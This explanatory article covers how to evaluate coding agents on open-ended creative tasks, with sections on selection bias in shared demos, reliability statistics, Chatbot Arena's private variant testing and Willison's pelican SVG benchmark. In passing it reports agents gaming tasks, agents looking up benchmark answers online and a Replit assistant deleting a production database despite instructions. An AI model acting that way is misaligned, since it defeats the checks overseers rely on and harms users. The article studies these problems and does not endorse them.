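# Evaluating coding agents on open-ended creative tasks, and why demonstrations are weak evidence of general competence

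## Demonstrations, evaluations and what each can show

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps using tools. People often judge these agents by what they have made, such as a playable game, an illustration drawn in code or a web browser. A demonstration is an output that someone shows publicly to illustrate what an agent can do, with no fixed rule for which outputs get shown. In a systematic evaluation, the testers fix the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring in advance and report all the results. The difference matters a good deal for open-ended creative tasks because they seldom come with an answer key, many results are acceptable, and quality depends partly on taste.

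### A historical example: Devin, 2024

The start-up Cognition launched Devin, an early coding agent, with both demonstrations and a benchmark score. In the announcement of 12 March 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) presented seven examples of the agent's work. In one video Devin built an interactive website and put it online, and in another it took on a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Wu also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. This was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six issues in every seven, a failure rate that viewers could not have inferred from the videos.

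The AI lab Answer.AI then tried the product for a month on work its staff needed done, and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive. Two of the three successes were the first tasks the team tried, so stopping there would have shown only successes. The trial also has weaknesses, because the team graded its own tasks and at least three of the failures involved nbdev, a notebook-based development tool that the agent could not get working. Even if the 20 tasks were a random sample, 3 successes would be consistent with a long-run success rate from about 5% to 36%.

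Agents have improved greatly since. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the figure was roughly twelve hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the figure for recent models at about a working week, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.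 Devin's failure rate in 2024 therefore doesn't show how often today's agents fail, but a reel of any agent's successes can still give a different impression from a count of all its attempts.

### What a coding agent does, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call and a note on the folder it is working in. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls and ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

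An agent's run ends when it sends a final message, but that message does not establish that the program works. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent fixing a bug with a failing test can verify its work by editing the code and rerunning the test until it passes. An agent making an illustration or a game can confirm that the page loads without errors, but it has no comparable signal to guide its work after that.

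A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a long project grows too large, the software replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost at this point. In a creative project, these can include the instructions that set the style.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The brief is the set of instructions that defines a task, and a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The harness measurably affects results. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 284 professional software tasks and found that GPT 5.4 passed 43.5% of runs inside Codex but 38.0% inside a minimal harness that offered only a command line. A test therefore scores a configuration, which is one model in one harness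 with fixed settings. A caption such as "made by Claude" omits most of these details.

### What makes a task open-ended

Anthropic advises test designers to choose tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. "Reject logins with an empty password" meets that standard, but "Make a relaxing game about trees" does not. Rewording the game task will not help much, because reasonable experts disagree about what is relaxing and the task leaves nearly every decision to the agent.

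Most creative tasks, though, have some parts that are easy to check and others that depend on judgment. A tester can check whether a game starts and whether its score rises when the player collects a coin, but these checks don't show whether anyone would want to play it twice. Drawing on experience, Willison (2026) writes in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* that models had for some time produced things that looked like games, but that getting one that was fun to play was the hard part. Willison, a programmer who writes regularly about these tools, was convinced by October 2026 that models could now make fun games with very little guidance, and credited Claude Opus 5.5 in particular. The evidence was four of Willison's own games that had turned out to be enjoyable to play. A screenshot or a thirty-second clip can show how a game looks but very little of how it plays,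 which is one reason creative work suits demonstrations so well.

### Three claims that one output can support

Suppose someone posts an impressive game that an agent built overnight. Readers may take it as evidence that the agent can build such a game at least once, that it usually does, or that it is competent in general. These claims need different evidence, but people move from one to the next without noticing.

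A single genuine run is enough to show that an agent can do a task at least once, even if forty earlier attempts failed. But there must be proof that the output works as it appears to, and that the agent rather than its operator did the part in question. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that an agent's average performance is different from the upper bound of what it can do. Demonstrations have an advantage in showing the upper bound, because a benchmark has to run many tasks automatically, which limits how long and expensive each one can be. A single well-supported run can attempt longer or more expensive tasks and give early warning of an ability that may soon be common.

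The claim that the agent usually succeeds is about a rate, so testing it requires running the same configuration on the same brief repeatedly and counting every run. One success is very weak evidence about a rate, even if the person who posted it didn't pick it from many attempts. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten runs raise that lower bound to about 74%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 successes in a row.

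Researchers summarize such repetitions with pass@1, the average success rate of a single run; pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per run will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as solutions that an agent can produce but does not produce consistently. The first claim concerns what an agent can produce, and the second concerns what it produces consistently.

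The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks, but on all 20 runs for only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run success rate, 66.50%, and succeeded on all 20 runs for 47.53% of the tasks. These are office workflows, not creative coding, but coding agents show a similar drop over far fewer runs. In the tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT 5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of single runs and passed all three runs on 29.2% of tasks.

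If every task had the same 43.5% chance of success, an agent would pass all three runs on only about 8% of them. The actual figure is 29.2%, which means the agent passes some tasks nearly every time and nearly always fails others. Its benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on a particular brief, and success on one brief is weak evidence about the average. Runs can also vary in other ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts success as one aspect of consistency, alongside whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money each time.

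General competence is the ability to do well reliably across a stated range of tasks, including ones that nobody chose to suit the agent. No number of runs on a single brief can establish it. That requires a sample of tasks from the whole range and an argument that the sample is representative. Psychologists call this requirement construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models and distinguishes face validity, whether a test appears at first sight to represent the ability, from content validity, whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. A game built overnight has high face validity as a test of software skill but almost no content validity, because it is only one task.

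Systematic evaluations can also fail to show general competence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the general ability, for example by calling a good score on a mathematics test "mathematical reasoning". Choosing the tasks in advance helps prevent evaluators from selecting only the successes afterwards, but it doesn't make the tasks representative of that ability.

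The results so far give reason for caution about assuming that success on one kind of task carries over to another. The Answer.AI team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed. That agent is now old, but a milder version of the problem persists. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Cognitive scientists' distinction between performance and competence is also relevant to generalizing from one kind of task to another.

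### What demonstrations usually leave out

The most obvious omission is the number of attempts, which includes attempts at other ideas as well as failed runs of the same brief. Someone who tries eight ideas for a game and posts the one that came out well has still selected a favorable result, even if that game needed only one prompt.

The operator's steering can also decide whether an agent succeeds. Anthropic's documentation encourages users of Claude Code to interrupt the agent, either by stopping it with a keypress or by typing a correction that it will read before its next step. This is sensible advice for getting work done, but it means that "the agent built this" may describe one prompt or several hundred corrections. In an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues recount, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose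 computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the task, but one succeeded with human guidance. Reporting only that success would have been accurate but quite misleading about the agent's autonomy. Willison's post on games is better than most in this respect because it includes the prompts and links to a full transcript for a game that took only one prompt.

Reused code and assets are harder for an outsider to spot. In February 2026 an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used an agent to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and claimed to have covered 94% of its features for about $1,100. According to Kapoor and colleagues, later analysts noted that the project relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already built, and doubted that the result would carry over to other kinds of software. An agent has a much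 easier task when it can check its work against thorough human-written tests than when it starts from an idea.

Viewers of a demonstration rarely learn how closely anyone inspected the result. Answer.AI asked Devin for a small example of a custom visual theme and received a page that looked right. When a team member tried to change the theme, they found that it had no effect and that the page was showing the default colours.

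Devin's Upwork video drew criticism on several of these counts. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client had asked for instructions on running a computer vision model on an Amazon cloud server, but Cognition gave the agent only the first sentence of the request, which did not mention this. Critics also found that the bug Devin was shown fixing was in a file it had created itself. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* describes the video as debunked. 80 Level grants that the agent did solve a task, though a different one from the client's, so the video can still support the claim that Devin could do that other task at least once.

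### Three ways to grade creative work

Evaluators who want measurements rather than impressions have to decide how to score the outputs. Most serious tests of creative work combine the three main methods.

Executable checks run the program and test what it does. A program's functional score is the share of specified behaviours that it passes. These checks are fast, inexpensive and repeatable, but they can reject good work that the test's author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. A badly specified task can also make a good agent fail, for example when the brief doesn't specify where to save a file but the check looks in only one folder. Checks can also be too lenient. On tasks that asked agents to reorganise code without changing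 its behaviour, Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model would have passed 60–80% of the time if only the tests counted. Scores fell by roughly 15 to 40 points when graders also considered whether the agent had finished the reorganisation and removed the old code.

Those graders are an example of the second option, an AI model that judges the output against a rubric, or list of criteria. In that benchmark, experts wrote each criterion as a separate yes-or-no question, about 17 per reorganisation task. A model judge can assess things no test will catch, such as whether a layout is cluttered, and can do so thousands of times. But it may judge the same output differently each time, and testers have to compare its verdicts with human ratings before relying on them. Models, like people, tend to answer inconsistently when a criterion is vague ("the game is fun").

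The remaining option is to ask people. Expert review is the standard against which testers calibrate model judges, but it is slow and expensive, and scores out of ten drift from one reviewer to another. Many comparisons of creative work therefore ask for something simpler: a voter sees two outputs made from the same brief and picks the better one. To turn a pile of such votes into a ranking, analysts commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns each competitor a strength and predicts

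P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of a − strength of b)))

If agent a has strength 1.2 and agent b has 0.5, the difference is 0.7, exp(−0.7) is about 0.50, and a should win about 67% of the votes between them. Equal strengths give 50%. In practice, a computer starts with the votes and finds the strengths that make them most probable. With only two agents, the difference can be calculated by hand. If one wins 67 of 100 votes, the difference is ln(67/33), or about 0.71.

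The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between competitors' strengths, so adding ten points to every strength changes no prediction. The scores are therefore relative, and the top agent on a list may produce excellent games or merely the least bad ones. The model also places all competitors on a single scale, so if voters tend to prefer a to b and b to c, it must predict that they prefer a to c. Actual preferences do not always follow this pattern. One group of voters may care about polish and another about surprise, and a single strength score averages over both groups.

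## Selection bias in shared examples

People tend to share what turned out well, so the outputs that circulate publicly are not a fair sample of what an agent produces. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias, and a short calculation shows how large it can get. Suppose an agent has probability p of building a good game from a certain brief, and n people each try it once. If their runs are independent, the chance that everyone fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

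1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that makes a good game 2% of the time will disappoint almost everyone who uses it. But if 200 people each try it once, the chance that at least one of them gets a good game is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and the people who get good games are the most likely to post their results.

### What one shared success is worth

Suppose 200 people each try a coding agent once, and a reader who sees a post showing a success wonders whether the agent succeeds 2% or 80% of the time. The standard way to weigh such evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. An 80% agent is all but certain to produce at least one success in 200 attempts, and a 2% agent does so 98% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.02. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the 80% rate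 a probability of 50.4%, so the post is almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

Now suppose someone announces a single run in advance, promises to show the result whatever happens, and the run succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.02, or 40 to 1 in favour of the 80% agent, so the same reader should move from 50% to about 98%.

| People who try once each | Chance that a 2% agent succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio favouring the 80% agent |
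|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | 1.02 |

Selection weakens a demonstration as evidence far more than small sample size does, though critics often dismiss demonstrations for being samples of one. The announced run is also a sample of one, and it is strong evidence against the 2% hypothesis. Collecting more examples selected in the same way doesn't solve the problem. If three of the 200 people post good games, the ratio rises only to about 1.3, because an agent that succeeds 2% of the time will produce three or more successes in 200 tries about 76% of the time. Three successes in three announced runs would give a ratio of 64,000.

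Knowing how many people tried and how many succeeded would help much more. Among 200 users, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time should produce about 160 good games and one that succeeds 2% of the time about four, so the counts would clearly distinguish them. The number of good posts is therefore informative, but only to someone who knows roughly how many attempts were made.

### The best of many runs

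Most creative outputs range in quality from poor to excellent, rather than simply succeeding or failing. If the quality of an agent's games follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 runs will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the agent's mean. The best of 100 will be about 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Much of this gain comes from the first ten runs. Only about one run in 16 is as good as the expected best of 10, so an operator who posts the best of ten runs is already showing an unusually good one.

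Selection also favours erratic agents over steady ones when there are enough runs to choose from. Suppose one agent's games average 60 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If each agent makes 10 games, the steadier agent's best game is expected to score about 68 and the erratic agent's about 65. If each makes 100, the erratic agent's best game is expected to score about 75 and the steadier agent's about 73. Someone comparing only the best games from those 100 runs would choose the agent that scores ten points lower on average.

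Popularity has a similar effect. If two agents are identical but 1,000 people try one and 10 try the other, the best game from the popular agent will be about 1.7 standard deviations better. A new model with many enthusiastic users will therefore have a better gallery of shared examples than an equally good model that few people use.

The difference between what an agent can do once and what it does every time follows from the same arithmetic. If every run has the same chance of success p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For ten runs, the two measures look like this:

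| Success rate per run | At least one success in 10 | Success in all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 60% |

Public showcases reflect something close to the middle column. Its values rise steeply while an agent is still poor, then are nearly the same for all success rates above about 50%. The values in the right-hand column hardly change until the agent is already good. When an agent improves from a 2% success rate to 20%, the public may see many more impressive examples, while anyone who depends on the agent still sees it fail four times in five.

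### From the operator to the press

An example usually passes through several rounds of selection before it reaches a reader. First, the operator chooses among ideas and runs. A company can do the same on a larger scale before a launch. Answer.AI found that Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks. At that rate, a company would need to try only about 47 tasks to fill a reel with seven successes. Companies also choose which version of a model to launch. Arena, a site where the public votes on the outputs of AI models, tells its users that developers "test many variations to find the best one" before a release.

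Social platforms then promote the posts that get the strongest reactions, and journalists choose from what is already circulating. Each round of selection adds to the bias. If 100 people each post the best of their 10 runs and a feed shows only the top post, its readers see the best of 1,000 runs, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a journalist picks the best from ten such feeds, the figure rises to about 3.9. These figures are upper limits, because people also react to jokes, novelty and famous names.

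An honest operator can remove only the first round of selection. If 200 people each post their first attempt, with the prompt, the full transcript and an accurate description, and the feed promotes one of them, the likelihood ratio for the reader is again 1.02. Following one person who posts every result avoids this problem, provided the reader chose that person before seeing the results.

Striking failures can also spread, which biases people's impressions of agents downward. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* opens with several that made the news, including one in which an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If an agent did something that destructive once in 10,000 sessions on average, the chance of at least one such accident in 100,000 sessions would be above 99.99%, so readers can infer very little about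 the rate from a headline. In creative work, a game whose hero falls through the floor may be shared more widely than a dull one. People then see the best and worst results but few ordinary ones, and there is no reason to expect the upward and downward biases to cancel.

To measure how representative shared outputs are, a researcher would need to compare them with the ones nobody posted. This is hard for outsiders because the unposted outputs are kept in private folders and company logs. On Arena, however, outsiders counted some of the hidden attempts.

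### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a site for ranking language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. The site ranks models rather than single outputs, but it let a developer enter several unreleased variants under code names, see their scores and release whichever it preferred. The other variants' scores stayed private.

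In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice as part of an audit covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. The site left private variants out of its published data, so they collected 5,864 match-ups themselves between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each one who they were. They traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place.

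These counts are approximate because a model can misreport its origin. They also cover the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, when the company had unusual reason to test. Several of the researchers disclosed that they also worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Even so, private testing was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, from LMArena (now Arena), counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside over 400 public models.

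A variant can come top for two reasons. It may be better than the others, or it may have been lucky in the votes. After 3,000 votes, luck alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 6 points. For N variants, Singh and colleagues approximate the expected excess of the top score over the average as

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

where σ_true is the spread in the variants' real strength and σ_noise is the spread due to luck. For 50 identical variants, this gives about 18 points. If the variants' real strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, they put the excess at about 56. The approximation runs somewhat high, since the exact expected best of 50 normal draws is 2.25 standard deviations and not the 2.80 that the formula implies. Using the exact value lowers the two estimates to about 14 and 47. In the researchers' main simulation, whose variants also differed in real strength,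 choosing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. A lead of that size means winning about 57% of votes against an opponent that would otherwise be an equal match.

The researchers also tried it on the live site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both pairs, so neither result shows a real difference in strength. But a developer free to publish only the higher score can benefit from this noise.

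### The operators' reply and the later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as votes arrive after release. It also said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine in the first months of 2025.

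In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. Luck matters less as votes accumulate, and the operators think a benchmark is meant to help people choose the stronger variant. They also criticise the simulation for drawing scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The simulation they criticised showed a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. The revised paper reports a gain of about 50, from a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them.

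The operators are largely right about luck. Their 11 points are close to the 14 that the exact calculation gives for identical variants, and either figure would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to only about 52%. The argument that selection finds better models is weaker because it assumes that models that do well on the site are better in general. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of the site's data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the gain need not carry over to live votes. Still, the result shows that training can improve a model's appeal on one kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

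Meta's Llama 4 entry raised a similar problem. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a version customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. In their first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operators said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this did not address the main point, since a developer could still choose that model from dozens and leave the other scores unpublished.

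The operators' defence, whatever its merits for models, doesn't apply to demonstrations. A developer who releases the best of 27 variants gives users that variant, along with any real advantage it has. But if an operator posts the best of 27 games from one agent, the next person to use the same configuration on the same brief gets a new run, which on average will be no better than the agent's mean. Thousands of votes limit the effect of luck on a leaderboard score to a few points, whereas a single posted game is subject to the full variation between runs. Running the brief again helps show how much of the result was luck, as fresh votes do for a leaderboard score.

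Arena has since changed some of its rules. It had promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. On 18 September 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that developers tested anonymously before release. The tag covers more models than the original promise, but it stays only until the model has "enough fresh votes", and Arena does not specify a number. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer who wants a score for a model just before its general release to confirm in writing that the version tested and the version released are identical. Arena removes the entry if they turn out to differ.

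Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* include neither measure. Developers may still test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and Arena gives them the results privately and then takes the variants down. The tag addresses the luck in a published score, but the public still cannot see how many variants a developer tried or how the others scored.

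Reporting every run is feasible when runs are cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, and shared all the logs. The logs showed that some apparent successes came from agents searching the web for the benchmark and its answers instead of solving the task, which nobody could have detected from the final answer alone.

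### Reliability has lagged behind accuracy

If agents were becoming reliable as fast as they were becoming capable, selection would matter less each year, because the best run and the typical run would converge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, tests whether this is happening. The team ran each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks. These were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which remained after the team excluded 24 with errors. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware.

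The overall reliability score averages three components: consistency (whether repeated runs turn out alike), robustness (whether performance holds up when tools fail or someone rewords the request), and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Over 24 months of releases, this score improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers suggest is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

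Newer models were much better at estimating their own chances of success, and most models still performed well when the team made tools fail at random. Rewording a request without changing its meaning caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models. A prompt that worked in a demonstration may therefore work less well when another person phrases it differently.

One part of the score measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails. The researchers take the agent's success rate p on each task and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 60% on a task therefore drops from 0.64 to 0.04, even though its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.001% to about 8%. The researchers chose a measure that doesn't depend on ability, and it serves that purpose, but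 an agent can become less consistent as it improves. A user deciding whether to rely on the agent would learn more from pass^k, the chance that it succeeds k times in a row.

Neither benchmark includes creative work, and the team used only one harness for each, so the gap may differ for games and illustrations. An agent also scores higher on consistency if it takes the same steps in the same order every time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable in open-ended creative work and suggest leaving the measure out of such evaluations. Someone who asks for a game five times may be glad to get five different good games.

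## The pelican on a bicycle: from one prompt to a controlled comparison

Since October 2024, Willison has given almost every major new language model the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file is text that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, and a browser draws them. A language model can therefore draw by writing code, but in this test it has to work out where the pedals go without seeing the result.

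The test falls between a demonstration and a systematic evaluation. The prompt never changes, and Willison posts bad drawings as well as good ones, which removes much of the selection that affects shared examples. But each model usually gets one attempt per setting, and Willison decides by eye which drawings are better.

Willison chose the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and pelicans can't ride bicycles (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, 2026). A model was therefore unlikely to have seen many such pictures to imitate. The test also suits the internet because a drawing usually costs a few cents and anyone can spot an obvious mistake, such as a detached wheel, at a glance. Castillo (2026) notes in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that the pelicans are often among the most upvoted comments in discussions of new models on Hacker News, a site popular with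 programmers. Google featured the test in its I/O keynote in May 2025, and by October 2026 a pelican on a bicycle had appeared in a music video by the Dutch rock band De Staat.

Willison calls the pelican test "probably the world's stupidest benchmark" in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, a talk from September 2026. It started as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, but people began to take it seriously because, for about a year, better models tended to draw better pelicans.

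### How the drawings changed

In mid-2025, models still struggled to draw a recognisable bird. One small version of Google's Gemma 3n drew what Willison (2025) described as something like a grey pig floating above a rail cart. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a goofy but recognisable pelican on a bicycle with spokes like a spider's web. When Willison showed Grok 4 its own drawing, the model described the bird as a duck or a chick. Mistral Small 3.2's attempt at a basket with a fish in it was a tiny orange rectangle containing a red dot.

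Models took longer to draw the bicycle frame correctly. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both got it wrong, although they were among the best coding models of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a very good pelican in February 2026, this time with a visible fish in the basket. In Willison's *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (September 2026), the bird had a leg on each side of the frame, its feet on the pedals and a small blue hat. One reader called the test "a solved benchmark".

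That was slightly premature, since some models still get details wrong. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro put both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the bicycle, and in November the pouch on Claude Fable 5.2's best attempt didn't quite line up with the beak. But the improvement is large and extends beyond pelicans. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes the leading models of late 2026 as much better than their predecessors at visual design when they work in code.

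A single model's drawings can also vary widely with its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. With the same prompt, a drawing from Fable 5.1 cost about 10 cents at the lowest of its five levels and $3.30 at the highest, which produced the best drawing. More effort doesn't always help. At its highest level, Fable 5.2 used up its limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) and returned no picture. Willison published the results from every level but featured the best drawing, so a reader who saw only that one saw the best of five attempts.

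### Why a famous prompt invites training

Once many people judge new models by one drawing, a lab has a reason to improve just that drawing. It could commission a few hundred good pelicans and train on them, which would be much easier than making the model better at everything. Labs pay attention to the test. In February 2026, Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle. In November, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a game built with Gemini 4 Carbon in which the player rides around the company's campus as a pelican on a bike.

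None of this proves that anyone trained for the prompt. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin denied it, writing "we do not hill climb on svg art", where hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise a particular score. A model could also learn from pelican drawings by accident, because Willison's gallery is public and labs train on text from the web. But most of the older examples there are bad, so learning from them would hardly help. The programmer Steve Cosman has made the web's training data even worse by publishing a collection of deliberately mislabelled pictures. Willison's link to it, *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles* (2026), shows a bear on a snowboard captioned as a pelican riding a bicycle.

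Willison's main reply, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), is that a lab that trained for this prompt would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican, Willison would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and a sharp drop in quality would expose the training. Willison also argued in the post that any such training was clearly failing, since even the best pelicans looked awful. That argument was reasonable in November 2025, but it is now weak because the drawings have improved so much.

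Willison has carried out the threat a few times. In April 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on a laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. Willison found this a little suspicious and tried both models on a prompt held in reserve, a flamingo riding a unicycle (*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, 2026). Willison preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly for a comment in its SVG code that read "Sunglasses on flamingo!" In the same month, a reader requested an opossum on an e-scooter, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 produced an animated drawing that no other model Willison tried came close to matching.

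These checks are evidence against the crudest form of cheating, in which a lab trains only on pelicans riding bicycles. But one person compared single drawings, and a flamingo on a unicycle is about as close to a pelican on a bicycle as another prompt can get. Publishing a reserve prompt also makes it useless for later checks, because labs can then train on it.

### Castillo's grid of 48 prompts

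In July 2026 Castillo ran a much larger version of the check. It paired each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat), giving 48 prompts worded nearly the same as Willison's. Seven models drew each combination three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Castillo requested the same reasoning effort from each. His program retried when a model returned no drawing or a broken one, which happened only 11 times.

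A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated every picture from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the two worked together. The judge score is the average of these three ratings. Castillo reasoned that if a lab had trained its model for the famous prompt, the model should draw unusually good pelicans, unusually good bicycles, or a pelican on a bicycle that was better than its other pelicans and bicycles would suggest.

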